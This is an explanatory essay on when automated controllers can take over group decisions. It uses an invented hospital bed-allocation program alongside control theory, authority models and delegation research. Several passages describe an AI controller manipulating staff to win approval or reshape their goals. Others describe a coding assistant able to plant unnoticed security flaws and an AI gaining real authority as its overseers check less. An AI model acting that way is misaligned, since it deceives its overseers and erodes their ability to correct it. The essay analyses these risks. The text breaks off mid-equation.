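# When an automated controller can take over a complex decision process from people

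## What it means to transfer control of a decision process

Groups such as flight crews, negotiating teams, shop staff and research laboratories make many consequential decisions by pooling what their members know. Engineers have automated parts of such work for decades, with aircraft that can land themselves and driverless trucks that haul loads around mines. It is harder for a machine to take over the whole activity, including weighing what different people know and want. Whether it can do so competently depends partly on the machine, but also on whether it can find out how the people understand the task, how easily it can influence them, and whether they can follow what it does.

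The question of how to divide work between people and machines goes back at least to 1951. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine* (Cummings, 2014) recounts how a committee of the US National Research Council drew up a list that year, ahead of a new national air traffic control system. The committee judged people better at exercising judgement and coping with variation, and machines faster and more consistent. Critics later objected that such a list encourages engineers to look for points where a machine can simply replace a person. The objection is stronger when several people share the job, because much of what a group does can't be assigned to any one member.

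### An invented hospital

At eight each morning, the operations manager of a hypothetical 600-bed hospital meets with the ward managers, the heads of surgery and the emergency department, and the person who runs cleaning and portering. Today 22 patients need a bed and the wards report 14 free. In twenty minutes the group decides who goes where, who can go home by noon and which planned operations to cancel. The meeting is a decision process, meaning a repeated activity in which one or more people turn information into choices that affect an outcome. Anyone who contributes information, judgement or action to it is a participant, including a surgeon who never attends but follows the group's decisions about which operations go ahead.

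Now the hospital installs a program that reads the bed records and the wards' reports, assigns each patient a bed, and sends orders to the porters and the operating theatres. The program is a controller, which means anything that senses the state of a process, chooses actions and carries them out. Instead of chairing meetings, the operations manager watches the assignments on a screen and can stop or correct them, which makes her a supervisor.

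A transfer of control happens when the controller, rather than the participants, comes to determine the choices in practice. If the hospital announces a transfer but the ward managers go on arranging beds by telephone, the managers still have control. Control can also pass to the program while the hospital keeps the meeting and its chair, if the group only reads the program's list aloud and goes back to work.

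### Three conditions

Real bed meetings give some idea of what the program would have to replace. Sutton, Tarrant and colleagues (2025) observed 29 meetings at three English hospitals and held 17 interviews with chairs and divisional leads for *How do staff work in NHS hospital operations management meetings*. Each hospital had a system that displayed beds and demand in near real time. Staff still spent much of their time reporting what the display didn't show, such as a broken lift, a patient who needed a hoist, or a ward with fewer nurses than its figures implied. *No size fits all*, a study of teams in several hospitals, describes two more bed-coordination groups that had bed-status software but still needed to ask their members before moving patients.

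A task representation is a person's working picture of a task, including its goals, relevant features, categories and constraints, and the effects to expect from an action. For example, one chair told Sutton and colleagues that surgery might report being 23 beds short, but that this figure assumes all 23 people waiting in triage will need a bed. The chair knew from experience that at least half of them would go home. Accessibility is how far the machine can obtain such a representation from records, statements, observed behaviour or sensors. According to cybernetics, the general theory of control, a controller's success depends on what it knows of the process, and a good part of this process is in people's heads.

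Sutton and colleagues call such knowledge unquantifiable and conclude that AI could not fully replace the people in the meeting. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, since they watched people work and tested no AI system. The chair's rule about surgery already includes a number, which a program with a year of triage records could probably estimate better than the chair does. Other items look harder to capture, such as a one-off event that no database has a field for or the strain in a colleague's voice.

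No single participant has all the information needed to allocate hospital beds. In *Token Economy–Based Hospital Bed Allocation to Mitigate Information Asymmetry*, Hiragi, Hatanaka and colleagues (2022) point out that bed managers have only a superficial view of the whole hospital, while each ward manager knows her own ward's capacity exactly but little about other wards. Operations researchers have computed bed assignments for years, but hospitals do not widely use them. Hiragi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of entering data from so many sources and of persuading staff to accept the results.

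Staff may also change what they report once a machine reads it. A ward manager who expects the program to fill every bed she declares free has a reason to declare fewer. Something similar happened in New Zealand after hospitals began to measure how long patients stayed in emergency departments. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* documents false records created by "clock-stopping". Staff at one hospital described patients who dropped off the information screen while the ward upstairs was still waiting for them. The paper also records real improvements at that hospital, including a discharge ward and a new operations unit.

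In a small experiment by Hiragi and colleagues, nine nurse managers played a game in which each ran a ward and set prices, in tokens, for accepting patients. A busy ward should charge more, so prices should reflect workload. In the first session, the players aimed to collect the most tokens; in the second, they were to decide as they would at work. Prices followed workload more clearly in the second session. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers did no statistical tests and the players had already practised in the first session.

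A controller can also influence staff deliberately. If its designers reward it whenever staff accept an assignment, it may learn that a ward manager agrees more often when a message mentions an elderly patient in a corridor, or when the preferred option appears beside two poor ones. Manipulability is how far a controller can change what participants believe about the task, want from it or do in it.

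People who are easy to influence are easier for a program to control but harder for it to serve well. The program can move patients only by getting porters, nurses and doctors to act, so it gains a means of control when staff respond to its messages. But the same messages reach the operations manager. If the program can persuade her to approve an assignment, her approval no longer shows that the assignment is a good one. If it can shape what staff want from the bed system, their consent to that system means much less.

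Comprehensibility is how far participants and supervisors can understand, predict and check the controller's actions in the time available. Suppose a surgeon learns at 8.20 that the controller has cancelled a hip replacement due to start at 8.45. She needs to know how the cancellation affects the rest of her list so that she can act on it, and what it was based on so that she can contest it. The basis might be a record that shows a recovery bed as occupied when the patient left it at seven. An explanation that reaches her at noon would come too late to help.

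### Degrees of control

Control seldom passes in one step. The program might begin by advising the meeting, later act unless someone vetoes it, and eventually act without review. The usual scale for such steps goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the ten-level version that Cummings reproduces, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human, at level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 it informs the human only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

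A single number is often too coarse to describe how automated a decision process is. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes types of automation as well as levels, so that designers can set a different level for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The invented hospital might automate its bed count completely and its choice of patients hardly at all. Cummings reports that other critics fault the scale for dividing work between human and computer and neglecting what they might do together.

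Another weakness of the scale for transfers of control is that it describes the formal arrangement, which can differ from practice. A hospital where the manager approves every assignment within two seconds is formally at level 5 but in practice close to level 7.

### Formal and real authority

This gap between rule and practice exists in hospitals even when no machine is involved. *Exploration of clinicians' decision-making regarding transfer of patient care* describes nurses and bed managers who matched patients to beds among themselves and sometimes bypassed the senior doctor's recommendation. The doctor had the right to recommend, but often didn't know the patient's history or the latest bed movements.

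In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective power to determine the choice. Their model has a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who can investigate and make proposals. Several projects are possible, and all look alike until someone investigates them. At least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal has probability *E* of learning what each project is worth, and the agent has probability *e*.

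If the principal knows the projects' values, she picks the one she likes best, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent knows them, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. She does so because they share some interests, so his favourite is worth something to her on average, whereas a project she picked without knowing the values could be disastrous. If neither of them knows, no project goes ahead. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the principal knows the values and *e* is the probability that the agent does.

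In this example, the operations manager is the principal and the program is the agent. The program is well informed 90% of the time, so *e* = 0.9.

| Manager informed (*E*) | Manager's own choice prevails | Program has real authority, (1 − *E*)*e* | Neither is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

When *E* falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the program's real authority rises from 0.18 to 0.72, even though no rule has changed and the manager can still overrule any decision. Aghion and Tirole name ordinary causes for such a fall. A principal who oversees too many activities has little time to study each one, and an urgent decision leaves little time to study it. A veto after the fact does not fully restore her control. If reversing a project already under way causes some loss, she will step in only when the gain exceeds that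 loss, so a mediocre assignment will stand once the porter has moved the patient.

How much the hospital loses depends on how closely the program's objectives match its own. Let *B* be the value of the manager's best choice and α*B* the average value to her of the option the program would choose, with α between 0 and 1. Not counting the time she spends, her expected value is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. With α = 0.9, the fall in *E* reduces this from about 0.96*B* to 0.85*B*, which a busy hospital might accept to save her time. With α = 0.3, it drops from about 0.85*B* to 0.42*B*. In the model, the principal knows how closely her interests match the agent's, but a hospital that buys a program may have to guess.

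Holding *e* fixed is a simplification. In the full model, a human agent works harder when the principal interferes less, so *e* rises when *E* falls. Software may not respond this way, but the reverse effect is still a concern, because a principal has less reason to inform herself when her agent is well informed and shares her aims. A better program could gain real authority both by knowing more and by giving the manager less reason to check. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, studies an organisation choosing between a human and an AI as decision-maker. It shows that an organisation that wants the human to keep making the effort to learn is more likely to leave the decision with the human and to invest less in the AI's reliability.

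Control over the options matters too. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI decision support and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers still formally sign off. A manager who carefully compares three assignments on her screen is not informed in the sense the model requires if the best assignment was a fourth that the program never displayed, though she may feel well informed. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a sensible test of whether an approval has substance: the approver must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation.

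### Decision handoff and trust handoff

Some forecasters of advanced AI have begun to use "handoff" for two things. A decision handoff means letting AI systems make decisions, including cases where a human formally approves but in practice follows the AI. A programmer makes a small decision handoff when she stops choosing how to organise her files and instead states a goal and accepts nearly everything the coding assistant suggests. A trust handoff means relying on AI systems not to do serious harm that they could do. Another programmer makes every design choice himself but lets the assistant write most of the code. If the assistant could plant a security flaw that he would not notice, he is relying on it not to.

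Either can occur without the other. The hypothetical hospital could let a program allocate parking spaces with no review, which would hand over decisions while putting almost nothing at risk. It could also limit a program to advice but give it an account that can alter patient records. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that a system's technical access may exceed what anyone has authorised it to do, so an assessment has to cover both.

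The idea of a trust handoff has no sharp boundary. A company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, yet few people would say that the shareholders have handed them trust in any special sense, since law, habit and self-interest all discourage it. Critics of the term would rather ask how much oversight remains and how many independent checks a system faces, which may well be easier to measure. The distinction between handing over trust and handing over decisions is still useful in disputes over whether to let AI systems make decisions on which a whole society depends, because a promise to keep a human in the loop addresses only the worry about decisions.

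### What "competently" requires

A program could gain full control of the hospital's beds and still manage them badly. A transfer is competent only if the outcomes are at least as good as those people achieved, judged by those people's own goals, in rare situations as well as on ordinary days.

The standard is the staff's actual record, so a program can meet it even if some operations are still cancelled. English hospitals routinely run with more than 90 per cent of their beds full, and the King's Fund, a health policy charity, expects regular bed shortages when occupancy is above 85 per cent.

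The controller has to pursue what the staff and their patients care about. A program that keeps every bed in use by sending people home too early fails to do this, even if it meets its target. Some goals are easy to overlook. For example, Sutton and colleagues found that chairs used the meetings to thank and encourage exhausted colleagues, which a bed count would not show. The controller also must not have changed people's goals to fit its results. Otherwise it could pass the test by persuading people to want whatever it delivers.

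Cummings finds automation weakest in rare situations. An optimising program can account only for the measurable variables its designers thought important, and no designer can list every relevant variable in advance. When an airliner lost its engines over New York in 2009, the captain had to judge whether he could reach an airport, and he chose to land on the Hudson River. The aircraft's automation helped him hold the glide. But people fail in rare situations too. In the same year, ice on the sensors of Air France flight 447 produced false readings, and the crew, who lacked the experience to cope with them, lost control and crashed. A controller therefore has to be compared with people facing the same rare situation.

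Averages can hide such days. Suppose the hypothetical program cancels one fewer operation than the staff would have on each of 360 ordinary mornings. On the other five, the hospital has lost power or is taking in casualties from a train crash, and the program cancels 40 more than the staff would have. Over the year the program still cancels 160 fewer operations, but the 200 extra cancellations on the bad mornings may include the patients who would be harmed most by waiting. If the bad mornings fall at random, a one-month trial has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them.

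## What theory says a controller must know

A program that allocates hospital beds well on ordinary days may fail after a train crash. Whether it copes depends on what information it can get, what actions it can take, and whether anyone can change its goals in time. Theorists have tried to state such requirements for any controller, from a thermostat to a government.

### Four requirements for being in control

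*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that depend on luck, such as winning an honest lottery. The definition separates whoever sets the goals from the system that pursues them. In the invented hospital, the managers set the goals, and the program, the porters and the wards make up the system.

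Control requires that people can set goals, and reset them when a goal becomes unattainable or stops serving its purpose. After a train crash, for example, a hospital may stop protecting its planned operations and try to empty as many beds as it can. The system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, because each intervention changes the situation. Once the porters have moved a patient, the program needs a fresh count before it sends the next patient.

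The system must also have requisite variety, which means enough capacity to counteract whatever disturbs the process. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must align closely enough with the goals of the whole that pursuing one helps to achieve the other. Only goals that affect the shared work matter here, so the hospital must account for a ward manager's wish to keep a bed in reserve but can ignore a porter's plans for his days off.

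Variety and alignment often conflict. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that limits its drivers' discretion. More freedom would help drivers get round unexpected problems, but it would also give them more chances to pursue their own aims. Similarly, a hospital rule against holding beds back stops ward managers who want a quiet day, but also those who have noticed that a patient is about to get worse.

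The framework leaves the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context, so it is better as a checklist than as a test. It helps show which parts of control a machine could take over. The program could run the whole loop of sensing, deciding and intervening while the managers kept the power to set its goals, though that power would be of little use if they couldn't tell when the goals needed resetting.

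### How many responses a controller needs

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published an exact form of the requirement of variety in 1956, called the law of requisite variety. Suppose that zero to seven unexpected patients arrive at the hospital overnight, and that the program can open zero to three extra beds. For any fixed number of extra beds, each number of patients leaves a different shortage, so each response can produce a given outcome, such as a shortage of exactly zero, for only one number of patients. Four responses can therefore produce that outcome for at most four of the eight possible numbers of patients. With eight disturbances and four responses, there must be at least 8 ÷ 4 = 2 outcomes.

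With *D* disturbances and *R* responses, the minimum number of outcomes is *D*/*R*, rounded up. The law is often stated in bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Eight disturbances are 3 bits and four responses are 2 bits, so at least 3 − 2 = 1 bit of variety remains in the outcome.

| Unexpected patients | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
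| Policy A: beds opened | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Policy A: beds short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Policy B: beds opened | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy B: beds short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Policy A reaches the minimum of two outcomes, but it leaves the hospital four beds short whenever more than three patients arrive. Policy B produces five outcomes, yet any hospital would prefer it. The law limits how far a controller can narrow the range of outcomes, whether those outcomes are good or bad. This limit matters most when few outcomes are acceptable. If the hospital can accept only a shortage of zero, no policy succeeds for more than four of the eight numbers.

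The derivation assumes that each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes. If the hospital could also divert every unexpected patient to a neighbouring hospital, that single response would leave no shortage, however many arrived, and the limit would disappear. Anyone applying the law to a real process has to check first whether the process includes such a response.

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety. The law of requisite variety applies to effective variety. If a rule requires a signature before the program can open a third bed, and everyone who could sign is asleep, the program has three responses and at least three outcomes remain possible.

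Poor information has a similar effect. Suppose the program receives only the word "quiet" or "busy" and always reacts the same way to each word. It will then use at most two of its four responses, so at least four outcomes remain, just as if it had lost the other two responses.

A bed meeting may have more variety than the program that replaces it, because the people in the room can telephone a surgeon, ask a family to collect a patient early, or borrow a nurse from another ward. A designer who lists only the responses in the bed records will underestimate what the group could do. But the program can compare thousands of assignments in the time the group takes to discuss one, so handing over the decision could increase variety in some ways and reduce it in others.

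### The good regulator theorem

Having enough responses doesn't help unless the controller matches them to the situation. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that matching them requires a model of the system. In cybernetics, a regulator is a controller that keeps some outcome steady. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* describes the claim as a stronger version of requisite variety, because it also requires the regulator to be, or have, a representation of the system.

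The theorem concerns a system whose state *S* takes each of its values with a fixed probability. The regulator observes the state and chooses a response *R*, possibly at random, and the state and response together determine an outcome *Z*. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible. The entropy *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*), where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*, measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

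The theorem establishes that, among all the regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy, the simplest always gives the same response to the same state. In symbols, *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*. The "model" in the title is this function.

The proof starts with a regulator that, in the same state, sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B. Always producing whichever of the two is more common overall would concentrate the outcomes and lower their entropy, so this regulator can't be optimal. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between several responses, but only if they all lead to the same outcome. It needs only one of them, so the simplest optimal regulator drops the rest.

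Few people would call the function *h* a model, because it can be a constant, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out. In the hospital that can divert every unexpected patient, a program that always did so would keep the shortage at zero without tracking how many patients came. Under the theorem, that constant response would still be a model of the night's arrivals. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper, because a model is usually meant to reconstruct a system's variables.

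The title refers to every good regulator, but the theorem covers only the simplest of the best ones. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, since a heating system that held a bedroom at a constant 5 °C would meet it perfectly. The regulator in the theorem observes the state directly, whereas a hospital program must rely on records. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators with imperfect knowledge, but still uses entropy to measure success.

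In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They take this as a sign that the 1970 result doesn't easily extend beyond its restricted setting, and they develop a different theorem for agents that act in an environment.

Chin and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby for the requirement that a decision-maker have a good model of its environment, including the later effects of its own actions. The requirement may well be sensible, but the 1970 theorem doesn't establish it, because the theorem covers a regulator that makes a single choice and leaves out any later effects.

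### What general competence reveals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a result closer to the claim in the older title. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They define a world model as an estimate of those probabilities with a limit on its error. Anyone with such an estimate can simulate the environment and plan in it.

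Their agent receives goals. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine in ten steps or find an engineer and alert her. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

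The theorem states that an outsider can recover a world model from such an agent just by giving it goals and watching what it does. If *P* is the true probability of some transition, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method amounts to offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a delivery robot calls a lift that arrives immediately with an unknown probability. An auditor gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways: press a green button and then have the lift arrive immediately on at most *k* of 100 calls, or press a red button and then have it do so on more than *k*. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier result. If the true probability is 0.7, it will press red when *k* is small and switch to green when *k* is near 70. The auditor can infer the probability from the switching point without looking inside the robot.

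The guarantee gets tighter as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. With δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error for a transition with probability 0.5 is at most about 0.075. For a transition with probability 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be this competent even if its behaviour doesn't reflect a one-in-a-hundred event at all. The hospital could not infer from a program's general competence that it had learned what happens when the power fails.

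Richens and colleagues also prove that agents whose goals concern only the next step need no world model. Such an agent can choose perfectly, yet an observer could learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. The main theorem could therefore apply to a program that plans a week of admissions, but not to one that fills the next free bed.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they tested failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as the goals got longer, roughly as the theorem predicts. This suggests that the assumption about failure may be stricter than necessary, though a result from a 20-state environment is weak evidence about a hospital.

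The theorem makes other substantial assumptions: the agent must observe the environment fully and follow a fixed policy without randomness, every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities must not change over time. The theorem also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan or that anyone has a practical way to extract it from a large system.

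*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these assumptions. It allows agents that act at random and environments that they observe only in part, as long as the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin could achieve half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing about what it knows.

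The result holds even when all the states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves. The agent needs the hidden probability to choose the right bet, even if it then wanders at random and never finds out whether it has won. The setup also has no penalty for taking a long time, and Cifuentes notes that the result may fail with one. Cifuentes adds that an agent whose goals refer only to its observations need not know the underlying world at all.

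The goals that people set for a controller help determine how much of their world it has to learn. A hospital might ask for patients to be in suitable beds, or it might ask for a screen that shows no patient waiting. A program could meet the second request without any knowledge of the wards, much as staff in New Zealand met a waiting-time target by stopping the clock.

### When people's beliefs are part of the process

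The states in these theorems could be the positions of a machine's parts, since none of the theorems refers to people. But when people share a decision process, its state includes what they believe and intend. For example, whether a ward can take a patient at ten o'clock may depend on whether a doctor intends to finish her discharge letters before or after her clinic.

If two situations look identical to a controller but require different actions, the controller will act wrongly in at least one of them. So when the right action depends on people's beliefs and intentions, the controller needs access to them or to good proxies for them.

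Suppose a ward manager reports no free beds. On half of such mornings her ward is full, and on the other half she is holding back a bed that she would release if asked. A program that receives only her report can either always send a patient or never send one, and either way it will be wrong on half of those mornings. If the ward's breakfast order reveals the true number of patients nine times out of ten, the program can use the order to cut its errors to one morning in ten, even though it has no information about why the manager holds the bed back.

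A proxy can therefore replace a full account of someone's thinking, at least for one decision. Past behaviour is a natural place to look for proxies, though the same behaviour can often fit several goals. The program could also ask the manager, but her answer will be useful only if she knows it, can put it into words, and isn't worried about what the program will do with it.

The inference has exceptions. If the hospital keeps an overflow ward that can always take one more patient, the same action works whether or not the manager has a spare bed, so the program doesn't need that information. Manipulability also matters in the theory, because a controller can make people easier to predict instead of learning more about them. It might persuade every ward manager to hold back exactly one bed each morning, which would reduce the number of disturbances and make control easier. But if the managers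 had been adjusting their reserves to the condition of their patients, the hospital would lose the benefit of what they knew.

Managers can game a proxy, just as they can game a report. If they start ordering an extra breakfast, the probabilities the program learned no longer apply. Richens and colleagues assume fixed probabilities, but that assumption may well fail in a process where many people react to the controller.

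### Dividing decisions between a person and a machine

A person and a machine often hold different pieces of the relevant information and can't easily exchange them. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies how to build a machine for this situation. The machine is a delegate: the person hands it decisions and doesn't review the results. In the terms of the previous section, it has real authority over those decisions.

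In the model, a set of yes-or-no features describes each case, and each case has one correct action, expressed as a number. The person observes some features and the machine observes others. Cases that look the same to the person form a human category, and she must treat them all alike. The machine has its own categories. The loss from an action is the square of its distance from the correct one, so an error of 20 produces four times the loss of an error of 10.

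For each of her categories, the person compares her own expected loss with the machine's and delegates if the machine's is lower. The team's loss is therefore Σ *P*(*C*) × min{ℓ_H(*C*), ℓ_M(*C*)}, where *P*(*C*) is the probability of category *C*, and ℓ_H(*C*) and ℓ_M(*C*) are the expected losses of the human and the machine in that category.

A hypothetical customer uses an AI agent to book flights and must set the highest price worth paying. For personal trips, the right limit is 100 when the market is low and 110 when it is high. For business trips, it is always 120. The customer knows what kind of trip she is making, the agent has data on the state of the market, and all four cases are equally likely.

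| Case | Right limit | Customer alone | Best stand-alone machine | Machine tuned to personal trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal trip, low market | 100 | 105 | 110 | 100 |
| Personal trip, high market | 110 | 105 | 115 | 110 |
| Business trip, low market | 120 | 120 | 110 | 100 |
| Business trip, high market | 120 | 120 | 115 | 110 |
| Average loss if it decides every case | | 12.5 | 62.5 | 125 |

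On her own, the customer does best to set 105 for personal trips. She is then wrong by 5 each time, which is a loss of 25. She loses nothing on business trips, so her average loss is 12.5. The best stand-alone machine has to average over both kinds of trip. It sets 110 in a low market and 115 in a high one, and its average loss is 62.5 for each kind of trip. Since she does better on both kinds, she never uses the machine, and the team's loss stays at 12.5.

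The machine tuned to personal trips sets 100 or 110 according to the market. Its average loss is 250 on business trips and 125 overall. But the customer handles the business trips herself and delegates only the personal ones, so the team loses nothing. This makes it the best machine to delegate to, even though it has the worst record on its own. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the advantage of designing for the team has no upper limit. In one family of cases, the loss with the best stand-alone machine grows without bound while the loss with the best delegate stays constant.

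The team's loss of zero in this example does not justify letting the machine decide everything. If the customer stopped sorting the trips, the loss would rise from 0 to 125. Even a machine redesigned to work alone would lose 62.5 at best, five times as much as the customer loses without help. But if the machine could find out whether a trip was for business, which the customer already knows, it could set the right limit in all four cases and reduce that loss to zero.

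### Finding the best delegate

The designer's problem is to choose which human categories the machine should serve and which it should leave to the person. The flight example has only four possible choices, but a customer who observes five yes-or-no features has 32 categories, which can be divided between the machine and the person in more than four billion ways.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best delegate is NP-hard. This means that, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no method can solve every instance in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of possible cases. That number doubles with each added feature.

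The result applies to a designer who knows everything relevant, including which features each party observes, how likely each case is and what the correct action is. A designer who knows less can't expect the problem to be easier. But the result concerns finding the exact optimum in the worst case, and some large families of problems are tractable. There is an efficient method if the features vary independently and the correct action is the sum of one part that depends on the human's features and another that depends on the machine's. There is another if either party observes only a few features that the other doesn't.

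A company could also release a general-purpose machine, see where people use it, retrain it for those uses, and repeat. Greenwood and colleagues simulated this procedure for problems in which features vary independently and the correct action is a weighted sum of them. The procedure often missed the best delegate, but its results came close to the best possible as the number of features grew. In the flight example, the procedure would fail at the first step because the customer never uses the first machine, so the company has nothing to learn from.

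A company that earns money whenever someone delegates might instead design the machine to attract as many decisions as possible. Greenwood and colleagues show that such a machine can be arbitrarily worse for the team than the best delegate, even when each person delegates only where it helps her. To get people to delegate one more category of decisions, the designer may have to make the machine less accurate in the categories where it was most useful.

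### If the person misjudges the machine

Everything so far assumes that the person knows which categories the machine does better in. This is a modest form of comprehensibility, since she doesn't have to understand how the machine works. Greenwood and colleagues suggest that she could learn the categories from experience or from other users. That seems reasonable if she later finds out what the right decision was, but a customer who has bought a ticket may never learn what the right price limit would have been.

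Suppose she delegates all her personal trips to the tuned machine but also some business trips by mistake. Each of these mistakes causes an average loss of 250, and half of all trips are for business, so the team's average loss is 125 times the fraction of business trips she delegates. If that fraction exceeds one in ten, she would have done better without the machine. If she delegates all of them, the loss reaches 125, twice that of the stand-alone machine. Specialising the machine therefore eliminates the team's loss when she delegates correctly, but increases the loss when she delegates the wrong trips.

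Distrust does less harm in this example. If she dislikes giving up control as much as an additional loss of 25, she will never delegate, and the team's loss will be the 12.5 she would have had anyway. Greenwood and colleagues point out that changing the model's delegation rule can account for such biases, but their methods for finding the best delegate may not work with the new rule.

### From theorems to real processes

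A theorem can rule out a controller before anyone builds it. If a process produces eight kinds of disturbance that each call for a different response, and a program has only four responses, better software for choosing among those four won't let it handle all eight. A theorem can also establish what follows if a process has certain properties, but somebody still has to find out whether the process has them.

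Hospitals violate several of the assumptions. Richens and colleagues require that every state be reachable from every other, but a patient who dies cannot be brought back. The probabilities also change as staff leave, diseases spread and managers change their habits. Greenwood and colleagues treat overshooting by ten as no worse than undershooting by ten, while a hospital would much rather have ten empty beds than ten patients without one. The conclusions may still hold for hospitals, but the proofs don't apply.

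*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) defines five levels of agency by what a controller may change while running. At the lowest level, everything is fixed. Higher levels allow the controller to adjust its own settings, switch between strategies, rearrange its components and finally revise its goals. Control theorists have long known conditions that keep a process stable under each kind of change, such as a limit on how fast the settings may move or how often the strategy may switch. Eslami and Yu find that further conditions apply when several kinds of change occur together, with delays between them. A hospital that tested each kind separately could miss an instability that appears only when they are combined.

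The hospital could check some of the assumptions directly by comparing what the bed meeting decided on past mornings when the hospital's records were nearly identical. If the decisions usually agreed, the records may contain most of what the group relied on. If they often differed, the group may have used information that the records lack, or it may have been inconsistent. To tell which, someone would have to find out what the people in the room knew.

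## Experiments on extracting experts' knowledge of a task

An engineer can capture people's knowledge of a task by fitting a model to their past judgements, asking them how they do the work, or training a program on large records of their behaviour. Researchers have tried each of these methods since at least the 1970s, mostly with individual experts rather than groups.

The measure of success depends on the machine's purpose. It might only need to predict a person's choices, including her mistakes, or it might need to do her job as well as she does by any method, or to identify her goals. A program that perfectly predicted the choices of the hospital's operations manager would repeat the errors she makes after a sleepless night. It could also identify her goals correctly and still be bad at allocating beds if it were designed only for that purpose. Few experiments measure more than one of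 these abilities.

### Fitting a model to a judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a simple formula could outdo the expert it imitated. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each read the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire. Goldberg compared the ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis.

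Goldberg modeled each psychologist with linear regression, which finds a weight for each of the 11 scores so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. The method uses only the scores and the ratings, whether the ratings were right or wrong, and not the actual diagnoses.

Such a model can still be more accurate than the psychologist because it is consistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two days, and these fluctuations make his ratings less accurate. The model removes the fluctuations, but it also omits any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express, for example that a high score on one scale matters only when another score is low. The model is more accurate if the fluctuations reduced the psychologist's accuracy by more than the omitted insight improved it.

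Goldberg could measure both effects. He expressed accuracy as a correlation, which is 0 for ratings unrelated to the diagnoses and 1 for a perfect match. His equations use four quantities:

- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and his own model.
- *G* is the correlation between the psychologist's model and that best possible weighted sum.
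- *C* is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and the diagnoses that the two weighted sums fail to explain.

The accuracies are then:

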